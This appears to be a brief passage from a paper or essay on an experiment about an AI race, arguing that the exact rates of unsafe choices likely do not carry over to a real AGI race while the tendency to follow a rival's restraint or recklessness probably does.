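The exact rates of Unsafe choices in the AI race experiment are unlikely to carry over to a real AGI race, because they depend on a small prize, a private risk and a rule that gives everything to whoever is half a step ahead. The tendency to follow a rival seems more likely to carry over, because matching a rival's restraint or recklessness is often the best response in the models of deployment and stopping described earlier. Executives might therefore do it after careful calculation as well as by instinct.
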